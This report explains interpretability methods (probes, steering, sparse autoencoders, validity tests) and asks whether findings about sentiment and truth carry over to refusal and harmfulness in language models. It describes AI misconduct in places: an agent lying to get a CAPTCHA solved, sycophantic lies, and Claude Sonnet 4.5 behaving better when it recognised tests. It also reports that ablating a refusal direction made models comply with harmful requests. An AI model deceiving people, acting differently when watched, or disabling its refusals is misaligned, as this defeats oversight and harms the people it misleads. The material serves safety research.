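# Using sentiment, truth and emotion to draw conclusions about refusal and harmfulness in language models

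## How a concept is located inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It gets from the prompt to a prediction through a long series of arithmetic steps on lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of such networks and try to find where in those numbers a given concept shows up. The concepts of interest for AI safety include refusal, harmfulness and deception, but researchers developed some of their methods and general claims on easier material, such as film reviews and simple true or false sentences. In this report, a study's proxy concept is the concept it examines, and its target concept is the concept its conclusion is about. Whether a finding about the proxy holds for the target depends partly on what kind of thing each concept is. It also depends on what the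 researcher measured, because "the model represents refusal" can mean several different things.

### Six concepts

Sentiment is how favourable a text is. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied it using template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and matching negative reviews with words like "horrible" and "hated". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth using statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is false. Sentiment and truth are properties of a text, so a person can judge them without a model, by reading the text and, if necessary, checking a reference such as an atlas.

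Emotion is less clearly defined than sentiment or truth. In a story by Tigges and colleagues, a character who loves or hates parties is invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "feels very" with a word like "excited" or "nervous". Both words describe an intense state, but only the first is pleasant. Researchers call pleasantness valence and intensity arousal, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) searches for these two scales inside models. The emotion in the gala story belongs to a character, but emotion can also appear in a user's request, which *EmoRSS* (2026) covers, or in the model's own reply.

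Harmfulness is a judgment about a request, such as a user asking how to make a bomb, the example Zhao, Huang and colleagues give in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. Refusal is the model's response when it apologises and declines. A model can decline a harmless request or answer a harmful one, and Zhao and colleagues find that harmfulness and refusal are also separate in the model's internal numbers. Researchers measure refusal in different ways. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The *EmoRSS* experiments also measure, without needing a reply, how strongly the model favours refusing words over complying words as its first token.

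Deception is also an action, and it takes more than a false statement. Marks and Tegmark exclude cases of deception from their definition of truth, such as an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by claiming to be a human with poor eyesight. They also exclude false statements that a model makes only to follow instructions, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation, and an agent can conceal or equivocate without stating anything false.

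### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector computed for a token at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and thousands in larger models.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector where it stands. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step, in slightly simplified form, as

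activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output.

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the sum, what layer 5 adds can still be present at layer 20, and an experimenter can add a vector too. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

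Anyone looking for a concept therefore has to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark chose the punctuation mark that ends a statement, after finding that copying activations around that point from a true statement into a false one shifted the model's answer about whether the statement was true. Arditi and colleagues looked at the tokens that a chat program inserts between the user's instruction and the reply.

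### From two sets of examples to a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The simplest way to find one is to compute the mean difference, which is the average activation on examples that have the concept minus the average on examples that lack it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three favourable reviews give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average to (4, 2). Three unfavourable ones give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The mean difference is (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). We score a new review along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so an activation of (4, 0) scores 3×4 + 1×0 = 12. The point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 9. If we use 9 as the cutoff, the new review counts as favourable.

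Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every candidate layer and token position, then kept the one that changed refusal most effectively on other instructions while having little other effect on the model. The resulting direction includes anything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. If a model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones, the direction may reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mix of the two.

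### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts from activations whether a concept is present. The score and cutoff described above form one such probe. Logistic regression, the common alternative, adjusts the probe's weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the toy example, the favourable reviews score 10, 17 and 15 and the unfavourable ones 5, 1 and 6. Every favourable review scores above every unfavourable one, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose the new review, which scores 12, turns out to be unfavourable. It scores above one of the three favourable reviews, so 11 of the 12 pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable review are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.92.

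A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. These detection rates matter more than the AUROC in uses where false alarms cause serious problems.

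A successful probe shows that the label can be extracted from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that early work largely assumed the model also uses what the probe finds. The probe may also have found the wrong concept. Marks and Tegmark trained one on nonfactual text in which the final token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. This probe accurately separated true from false statements about the meaning of Spanish words, so a test on those alone would have suggested that it detected truth. It succeeded there because the true statements were also the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95 for the largest model). On some other datasets, especially those where the false statements were more probable, it did worse than chance.

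*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on a representation that lacked the feature defining the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe scored about 50 percent, as expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose as the correlation between the concept and the task increased, even though the defining feature was still missing.

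### Steering, and what it proves

Steering means changing activations along a direction to see whether the model's output changes. In the toy example, adding (3, 1) to the unfavourable review at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), the position of one of the favourable reviews. Another method, ablation, removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction.

Tigges and colleagues gave a model an enthusiastic opening to a film review and subtracted multiples of a sentiment direction from its activations. As the multiples grew, the continuations became steadily more negative. Ablating the direction removed 76 percent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal. When they added it while a model was answering a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

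Intervening on a direction gives causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot supply, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction means. Marks and Tegmark steered with the mean difference between likely and unlikely text. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes a model treat false statements as confidently true, this direction scored 0.70 in a mid-sized model, close to the 0.77 of a direction built from true and false statements about cities. They could not fully explain this result. Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention may disturb several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour by an unintended route.

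A direction that works on one kind of text may not work as well on another. Tigges and colleagues replaced the part of an activation along their mean-difference direction with the corresponding part from a text of opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's prediction in 82 percent of template reviews and 17 percent of real ones. Using a random direction reversed fewer than 1 percent of either, so the effect on real reviews was small but genuine.

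### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The formula multiplies the numbers in the same position in each vector, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 1) and (1, 2) it gives 5 / (√10 × √5), or about 0.71; for (3, 1) and (−1, 3) it gives 0.

Tigges and colleagues computed a sentiment direction in five different ways. The cosine similarities between the results ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and they concluded that all five were noisy versions of a single direction. Similarities this high are informative because they rarely occur by chance, but low ones are much less so. Two random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default. Lee, Canby and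 colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against earlier claims that models give separable concepts perpendicular directions.

The geometry of a concept also includes how many dimensions it takes up. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. Geometry alone cannot show that a direction affects behaviour, because it does not involve the model's output.

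### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to name a concept before they can find it with a mean difference or a probe, but they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming one. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The training objective penalises both poor reconstruction and having many active features. People then name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

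In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features to analyze a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. So most of the features that aligned closely with the probe had little effect on the answer. The SAE's reconstructions were imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, so its features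 may miss some of what drives the answer.

### Base and instruct models

A base model has only been pretrained to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline harmful requests, which makes it an instruct model, or chat model. Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment direction in base models. Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 chat models because they needed models that reliably refuse. The two findings concern different stages of training as well as different concepts.

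### The linear representation hypothesis

Describing concepts as directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form holds that every concept a network uses has a direction, while its weak form holds that some do. The circular representation of weekdays counts against the strong form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rates the strong form as "almost certainly false" for today's standard architecture but finds abundant support for the weak form, listing sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the examples.

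The weak form is safe partly because it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues observe that any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some" concepts it covers. They propose that a claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, concept and data, and should hold only if a linear probe predicts the concept there with an error below a stated tolerance. They treat whether the model uses the representation as a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test.

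The survey gives two examples in which a result for one concept did not hold for a closely related one. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent on the same boards. Two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, had a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital, but researchers found none for the relation between a company and its chief executive, probably because the training text mentions countries together with their capitals far more often.

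## Why easier concepts are studied first, and what the inference to safety assumes

Lee and colleagues use cases like that of capitals and chief executives to warn more generally that evidence that a model represents one concept linearly does not justify the same claim about another. Several papers on safety concepts nevertheless start from evidence about sentiment and truth.

### The practice in published papers

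Arditi and colleagues open their study of refusal with the linear representation hypothesis and support it with earlier work on harmlessness, truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic. That work gave them a reason to look for a refusal direction, but their conclusion does not depend on it because they then tested refusal itself.

In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) list truthfulness, sentiment and refusal in one sentence of their background section as concepts with directions "that can be both probed and causally manipulated". Different researchers established this for different concepts, in different models. Pham and colleagues contribute a steering method, which they test on both refusal and truthfulness. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) refer to "concepts" in general in their method's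 full name, but their title mentions only finding refusal directions, and they test the method on refusal.

Other papers study a general question using only easier concepts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that experiments do not identify a unique steering vector for a trait. Its tests cover formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal, harmfulness or deception. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) test truthfulness and sentiment, and name both concepts when stating their main result.

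The alternative is to test the assumption on the concept of interest. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests whether a single direction captures the difference between prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for recalling facts.

These examples do not show how common the practice is. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025, but a paper that uses the term does not necessarily follow the practice. They also observe that many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They warn that when the supporting evidence comes from other layers or unrelated concepts, this assumption "can create an illusion that a choice of methods is theoretically justified".

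### Why researchers start with sentiment and truth

Easier concepts are studied first partly because their labels already exist. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, and answers from TruthfulQA, a question set that marks each answer as true or false. Refusal has no ready-made labels because whether a prompt leads to refusal depends on the model, so researchers have to check the prompts on each model they add. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) started with 269 sets of four prompts, two that a model should refuse and two similar ones that it should answer. Only 213 sets produced the expected pattern in all six models.

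Matched pairs are also simpler to write for easier concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses 50 word pairs for each contrast, such as "happy" and "sad" for sentiment. The two words in a pair play similar roles in a sentence, so the mean difference should contain little besides sentiment. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four collections of harmful requests and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two groups may also differ in topic, length and style.

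A matched pair can still fail to capture the concept. For truthfulness, *Concept Component Analysis* pairs "earth" with "flat-earth" and "doctor" with "wizard", although a single word is neither true nor false. Lee and colleagues point out a similar problem in studies of "gender", where one examined pairs like "king" and "queen" and another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses.

Researchers can also study sentiment and truth without a chat model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an experiment in which linear probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining. A study of refusal usually also has to account for the effects of post-training.

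Finally, easier concepts are safer to work with. A successful sentiment experiment might make a model write a negative film review. But when Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, Llama-3 8B Instruct wrote a defamatory article it had previously refused to write, about a US president's supposed heroin addiction. They also made the ablation permanent by editing models' weights, which raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B fulfilled from 7 to 79 percent on a standard test set. Publishing such a method helps researchers understand refusal, but it also helps anyone who wants to disable it.

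The main argument against these proxies is that the traits that make a concept easy to study can also make it unrepresentative. Emotion, for instance, leaves clear traces in vocabulary. Anthropic researchers reported emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and expect that some of their findings may apply to other concepts. To show that the directions encode emotions rather than emotion words, they used stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in stories on new topics. Directions built only from the names of the emotions reached an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

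The original stories were not public, so this replication tested the procedure rather than Claude. It shows that word associations alone can produce much of the evidence. This is a problem for extrapolating to harmfulness, because a harmful request can consist entirely of ordinary words.

### The strongest case for using a proxy

Neel Nanda and colleagues defend the general strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They want to make future AI systems safe, but those systems will differ from current ones in many ways, so researchers can rarely study that goal directly. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about how much progress they have made.

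The main example from Nanda and colleagues is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues regard this as one of the best available ways to predict which methods will work on more capable models.

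They also think proxy tasks would have improved their own earlier work on SAEs. They had measured progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, but they learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on SAE features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction was mostly wrong.

This defence also applies beyond proxy concepts. In the Sonnet example, the concept stays the same and only the model changes. A study that uses sentiment to learn about deception changes the concept as well, so its conclusions need more evidence. By Google DeepMind's criterion, success with sentiment should raise confidence in a method somewhat. Failure would probably be more informative, because if a method cannot find sentiment, which has clean labels and obvious vocabulary, there is little reason to trust it to find deception.

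Nanda and colleagues also describe how a proxy can mislead. In their example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports their approach, is mainly concerned that a proxy task becomes more likely to drift away from the goal the more researchers optimise for it.

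A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. This is a good reason to study sentiment for its own sake, but it is not evidence that refusal works the same way.

### The premises of the inference

The step from a proxy concept to a target concept has this form:

1. Property P holds for the proxy.
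2. The proxy and the target are alike in whatever makes P hold.
3. Therefore P holds for the target.

An experiment on film reviews can show that a single direction captures sentiment, but not that refusal is similar enough to sentiment for the same result to apply. That depends on why a single direction captures sentiment.

The result for sentiment has several possible explanations, which lead to different conclusions about refusal. *Beyond the Black Box* describes theoretical work according to which next-token prediction and the training algorithm together push models toward linear representations. If this explains the result, many other concepts should have linear representations too. If the result instead arises because certain words appear together very often in the training text, as seems to be the case for countries and capitals, a rarer concept may lack a linear representation. If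 the probe responds to emotional vocabulary, the result may not apply to any concept without a vocabulary of its own.

We can't yet tell from theory which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical results cover only a model's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. They conclude that nobody can yet explain why only some concepts are represented linearly in a given model, layer and dataset.

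Accuracy can fall sharply when a test becomes broader. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75 percent of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". It solved fewer than 30 percent of a larger set, so the original result was a poor guide to analogies in general.

The inference to refusal is stronger if a property holds for sentiment, truth, humour and topic than if it holds for sentiment alone. But researchers chose many of these concepts because they are easy to label, and concepts that are easy to label may also tend to have simple representations. Results from ten easy concepts may therefore provide much less evidence about a hard one than results from ten concepts chosen at random.

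### Three uses of a proxy

How alike the concepts need to be depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

Sentiment is useful to a researcher who only wants to validate a method, because people can easily check whether the method gave the right answer. Sentiment and the target concept do not need to have the same geometry, but the method must not rely on something that only sentiment has, such as telltale words. The natural next step is to run the same method on the target, as Pham and colleagues did with harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues think that most safety-relevant work on current models contributes by showing which methods work.

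Showing that refusal occupies one direction requires measuring refusal itself. Finding that sentiment occupies one direction is at best a reason to expect the same of refusal. Even a successful steering experiment on refusal would not settle the matter, because a concept with several dimensions can still respond to steering along one of them.

Separate studies of two concepts cannot show that they interact, for example that making a model's state more pleasant makes it refuse less. Sentiment and refusal could each have a perfect linear representation without affecting each other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on the geometry of refusal and truthfulness describes one concept at a time, not how distinct concepts relate. To show an interaction, a researcher has to change one concept and measure the other in the same model, then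 compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, because any sufficiently large disturbance may change how often a model refuses.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem because they cannot observe honesty or intelligence directly. They use the term construct validity for how well the evidence supports the claim that a test measures a particular concept. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) require that different methods of measuring the same concept agree (convergent validity) and that measurements of different concepts not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Marsh and colleagues (2026) say the approach is still highly cited.

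Several methods are required because every test score reflects both the concept and the way of measuring it. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a study of attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their father and their boss had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). The study also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. For attitude toward the boss, the interview and checklist scores had a correlation of −0.10. The interview scores apparently reflected the interview method more than attitudes toward bosses, so the 0.64 correlation is weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority.

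The same thing could happen with probes. Suppose a researcher scores 200 requests for negative sentiment and harmfulness, measuring each concept once with a probe and once by asking the model directly ("How harmful is this request?"). The table gives invented correlations between the four scores.

| | Sentiment, probe | Harmfulness, probe | Sentiment, question | Harmfulness, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
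| Sentiment, probe | – | | | |
| Harmfulness, probe | 0.80 | – | | |
| Sentiment, question | 0.30 | 0.25 | – | |
| Harmfulness, question | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |

The table makes it unlikely that the model represents sentiment and harmfulness in nearly the same way, even though the probes for them have a correlation of 0.80. When the researcher asks the model directly, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.20. The two measurements of harmfulness have a correlation of 0.30, barely more than the 0.25 between harmfulness on one method and sentiment on the other. Most of the 0.80 therefore seems to come from the probes. Perhaps the positive examples in both training sets were longer than the negative ones, and both probes learned to detect length. A researcher who used only probes would not see the other correlations and might conclude that the model represents the two concepts in nearly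 the same way.

If sentiment and harmfulness were really related, their correlation would be about the same whichever methods the researcher compared. It might be about 0.50, for example, while the two measurements of harmfulness had a correlation of 0.70.

The methods also have to be different enough. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different methods validity. A mean difference and a logistic regression computed from the same prompts are similar methods, since any flaw in the prompts affects both. The high cosine similarities that Tigges and colleagues found between their sentiment directions are therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

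### Applying these tests to language models

In 2026, researchers began to apply the same ideas to the inside of language models. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) starts with a simple case in which a score has a perfect AUROC even though it also depends on something it isn't meant to measure. Suppose a restaurant review gets 1 for good service and 0 for bad service, and likewise for food. A pure service score is the service number. A mixed score adds half the food number, so it is 1 or 1.5 when the service is good and 0 or 0.5 when it is bad. Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1, but the mixed score also changes when only the food changes.

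Klein found the same problem in real probes. He trained probes to score opinions of the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service matched 90 percent of the time. He then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed in the opinion of the food but not of the service. Some probes had statistically equivalent AUROCs, but changing the food opinion affected their scores by very different amounts. In Qwen2.5-7B, it moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. When food and service opinions were unrelated in the training data, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2 and 28 percent.

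Klein's main experiments concern sentiment and occupation, so applying the results to harmfulness is an inference from easier concepts. The inference is fairly strong because Klein changed the correlation in the training data and saw the effect change with it. Sets of harmful and harmless prompts can contain the same kind of correlation, for example if the harmful prompts are also more hostile in tone. Klein's remedy is to choose probes by how well they do when the two attributes disagree. This made the probes less sensitive to the unwanted attribute wherever probes chosen the usual way were sensitive to it, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. However, it protects only against attributes that the researcher has thought of and labelled.

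Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* whether a direction that separates good from bad outcomes represents valence. A model moves through a maze described in text until a wind carries it to a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. In some runs, a message announces the outcome three steps ahead. After landing, the model sees its score change as either a number or a sentence.

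The direction passed the convergent test. When Li and colleagues computed it from numerical reports and applied it to sentences, it kept at least 87 percent of its above-chance AUROC. It did much worse on the discriminant test, where a direction computed from announced outcomes kept only 24 to 55 percent of its above-chance AUROC on unannounced ones. If the direction represented only how good the outcome was, an earlier announcement should not have mattered once the model knew its score.

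The steering results were also mixed. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction changed 3.8 percent of the model's moves, while each random direction changed at most 1 percent. But removing it left the effect of a good or bad announcement almost unchanged, so the model did not depend much on the direction at the layer tested. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but is not a pure measure of valence. If they had tested only the two kinds of report and steering, they could easily have called it a valence direction.

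The target concept can fail such tests too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked them in a similar order. For refusal, safety detection and bias, agreement between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and was often close to zero or negative. A safety concept may have several dimensions, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad. But if "refusal" covers several behaviours, a finding about sentiment may carry over to only some of them.

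## Post-training preserves truthfulness but changes refusal

The most direct way to test whether a finding about one concept applies to another is to study both in the same models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with truthfulness and refusal, testing whether a direction found in a base model still works after post-training. If it does, developers could build a probe once on a base model and reuse it on every chat model made from that base. The truthfulness direction still worked but the refusal direction mostly didn't, so a researcher who tested only truthfulness and assumed the same of refusal would have been wrong.

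### Truthfulness before and after post-training

Du and colleagues worked mainly with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model, and a model post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example replies. A different developer made the SFT model from the same base model, so it isn't an earlier version of Meta's instruct model, though Du and colleagues describe it as an intermediate stage.

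For truthfulness, they used six sets of true and false statements, about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science. In each version of the model, they computed the difference between the mean activations at the end of true and false statements, and used this direction as a probe. To test whether post-training had preserved the base model's direction, they applied the base model's probe to the instruct model's activations and compared it with the instruct model's own probe. They built each probe from five of the sets and tested it on the sixth.

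They also steered with each direction. A model saw four example statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and had to label a fifth. The steering score is the change in the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. For example, if this difference averages −0.8 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, the score is (0.82 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.9.

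The table gives the results for the instruct model.

| Test statements | Probe accuracy, instruct direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering score, instruct direction | Steering score, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
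| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General science | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Swapping the probes changed accuracy by less than 4 points, and the base model's probe was better on three of the six sets. On the SFT model, the difference was at most 2.2 points. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, where the base model's probe was up to 4.7 points more accurate than the instruct model's own. Du and colleagues dropped a fine-tuned Mistral model from these tests because its results were no better than guessing, so the finding is based on three post-trained models.

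The truth direction probably survives post-training because it comes from pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with a copy whose weights were random. Probes for true and false statements about animals reached an AUROC of 1.0 in the pretrained model and 0.50 to 0.58 in the random copy.

Other kinds of truthfulness are less stable than the truth of simple statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) studied sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about the world, detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training had apparently moved the models' representation of sycophantic lies further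 from that of other falsehoods.

### The same question for refusal

Du and colleagues used the method of Arditi and colleagues to find each model's refusal direction, including the search for the most effective layer and token. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models, whereas the three models' truthfulness directions were very similar to one another.

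Directions that point different ways can still have the same effect, so the steering results matter more. Du and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations while it answered 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
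| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The contrast with truthfulness is strongest in the Llama instruct model, which refused every harmless prompt under its own refusal direction but 8 percent under the base model's. The contrast is much weaker in the SFT model, where the base model's direction caused refusal in 85 percent of cases, more than it did in the base model.

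Du and colleagues call the 85 percent abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that later training on preferences between replies reduced this inclination in the instruct model. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in developer and training data. Whatever the cause, the base direction evidently contains something that can trigger refusal in at least one post-trained model.

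The SFT model's direction, by contrast, made the instruct model refuse 98 percent of harmless prompts. Different developers had post-trained these two models from the same base model, and the models' refusal directions had almost the same effect when added. The two directions therefore seem to share something that the base model's direction lacks.

Removing a direction tests whether a model depends on it. With its own refusal direction removed, the Llama instruct model refused almost no harmful requests, but removing the base model's direction made little difference. Gemma's results were similar. But in Qwen, removing the base model's direction eliminated most refusals, nearly as many as removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count Qwen as confirming that refusal directions do not transfer from base models, but its results look more like partial transfer.

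### Differences between the two tests

Du and colleagues tested truthfulness and refusal in different ways, and some of these differences could make refusal look less stable than it is.

One difference is that the truthfulness test compares the probabilities of two words, while the refusal test, like that of Arditi and colleagues, looks for stock phrases in the reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares phrase matching with LlamaGuard-3, a model that checks content for safety, on harmless prompts that look dangerous. For the Gemma-2-9B base model, the refusal rate was 0.4 percent by phrase matching and 3.2 percent by LlamaGuard-3. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 36.0 percent by phrase matching and 0.0 percent by LlamaGuard-3. Nguyen and colleagues think phrase matching misses refusals by base models because these models don't reliably use the standard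 phrases. They also found that strong steering could reduce a model's output to the word "I" repeated, which a phrase matcher might count as a refusal.

Scoring errors like these make the 59 and 85 percent figures uncertain. They are less likely to explain the 8 percent figure, because the removal test supports the same conclusion. With the base direction removed, Llama instruct still refused a request about explosives, replying "I can't fulfill that request".

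The two tests also differed in their prompts. In the truthfulness test, every version of the model received the same text. In the refusal test, the prompt changed along with the model. The post-trained models received prompts in their official chat formats, while the base models received prompts in formats that Du and colleagues wrote for them, such as "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it.

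Changing the prompt alone can change a direction, even for truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For simple factual statements, the instruction made the probe directions in early and middle layers almost perpendicular to those found without it. The truthfulness direction might also have looked less stable if Du and colleagues had varied the prompt when testing it. But the prompt can't fully explain the result for refusal, because Gemma's two formats were nearly identical and its base direction still caused refusal in only 9 percent of cases.

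The tests also used activations from different tokens. Du and colleagues took the truthfulness direction from the end of the statement, but the post-trained models' refusal directions from the tokens between the request and the reply. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning affects these positions differently. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions and maths problems, to produce 138 new versions. Such training can weaken refusal by accident, and did in 84 of them. They then took probes trained on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to the new versions.

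At the last token of the request, the old probes worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the results depended on whether refusal had been weakened. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores. Versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 percent of the original gap, compared with 87 percent for the others.

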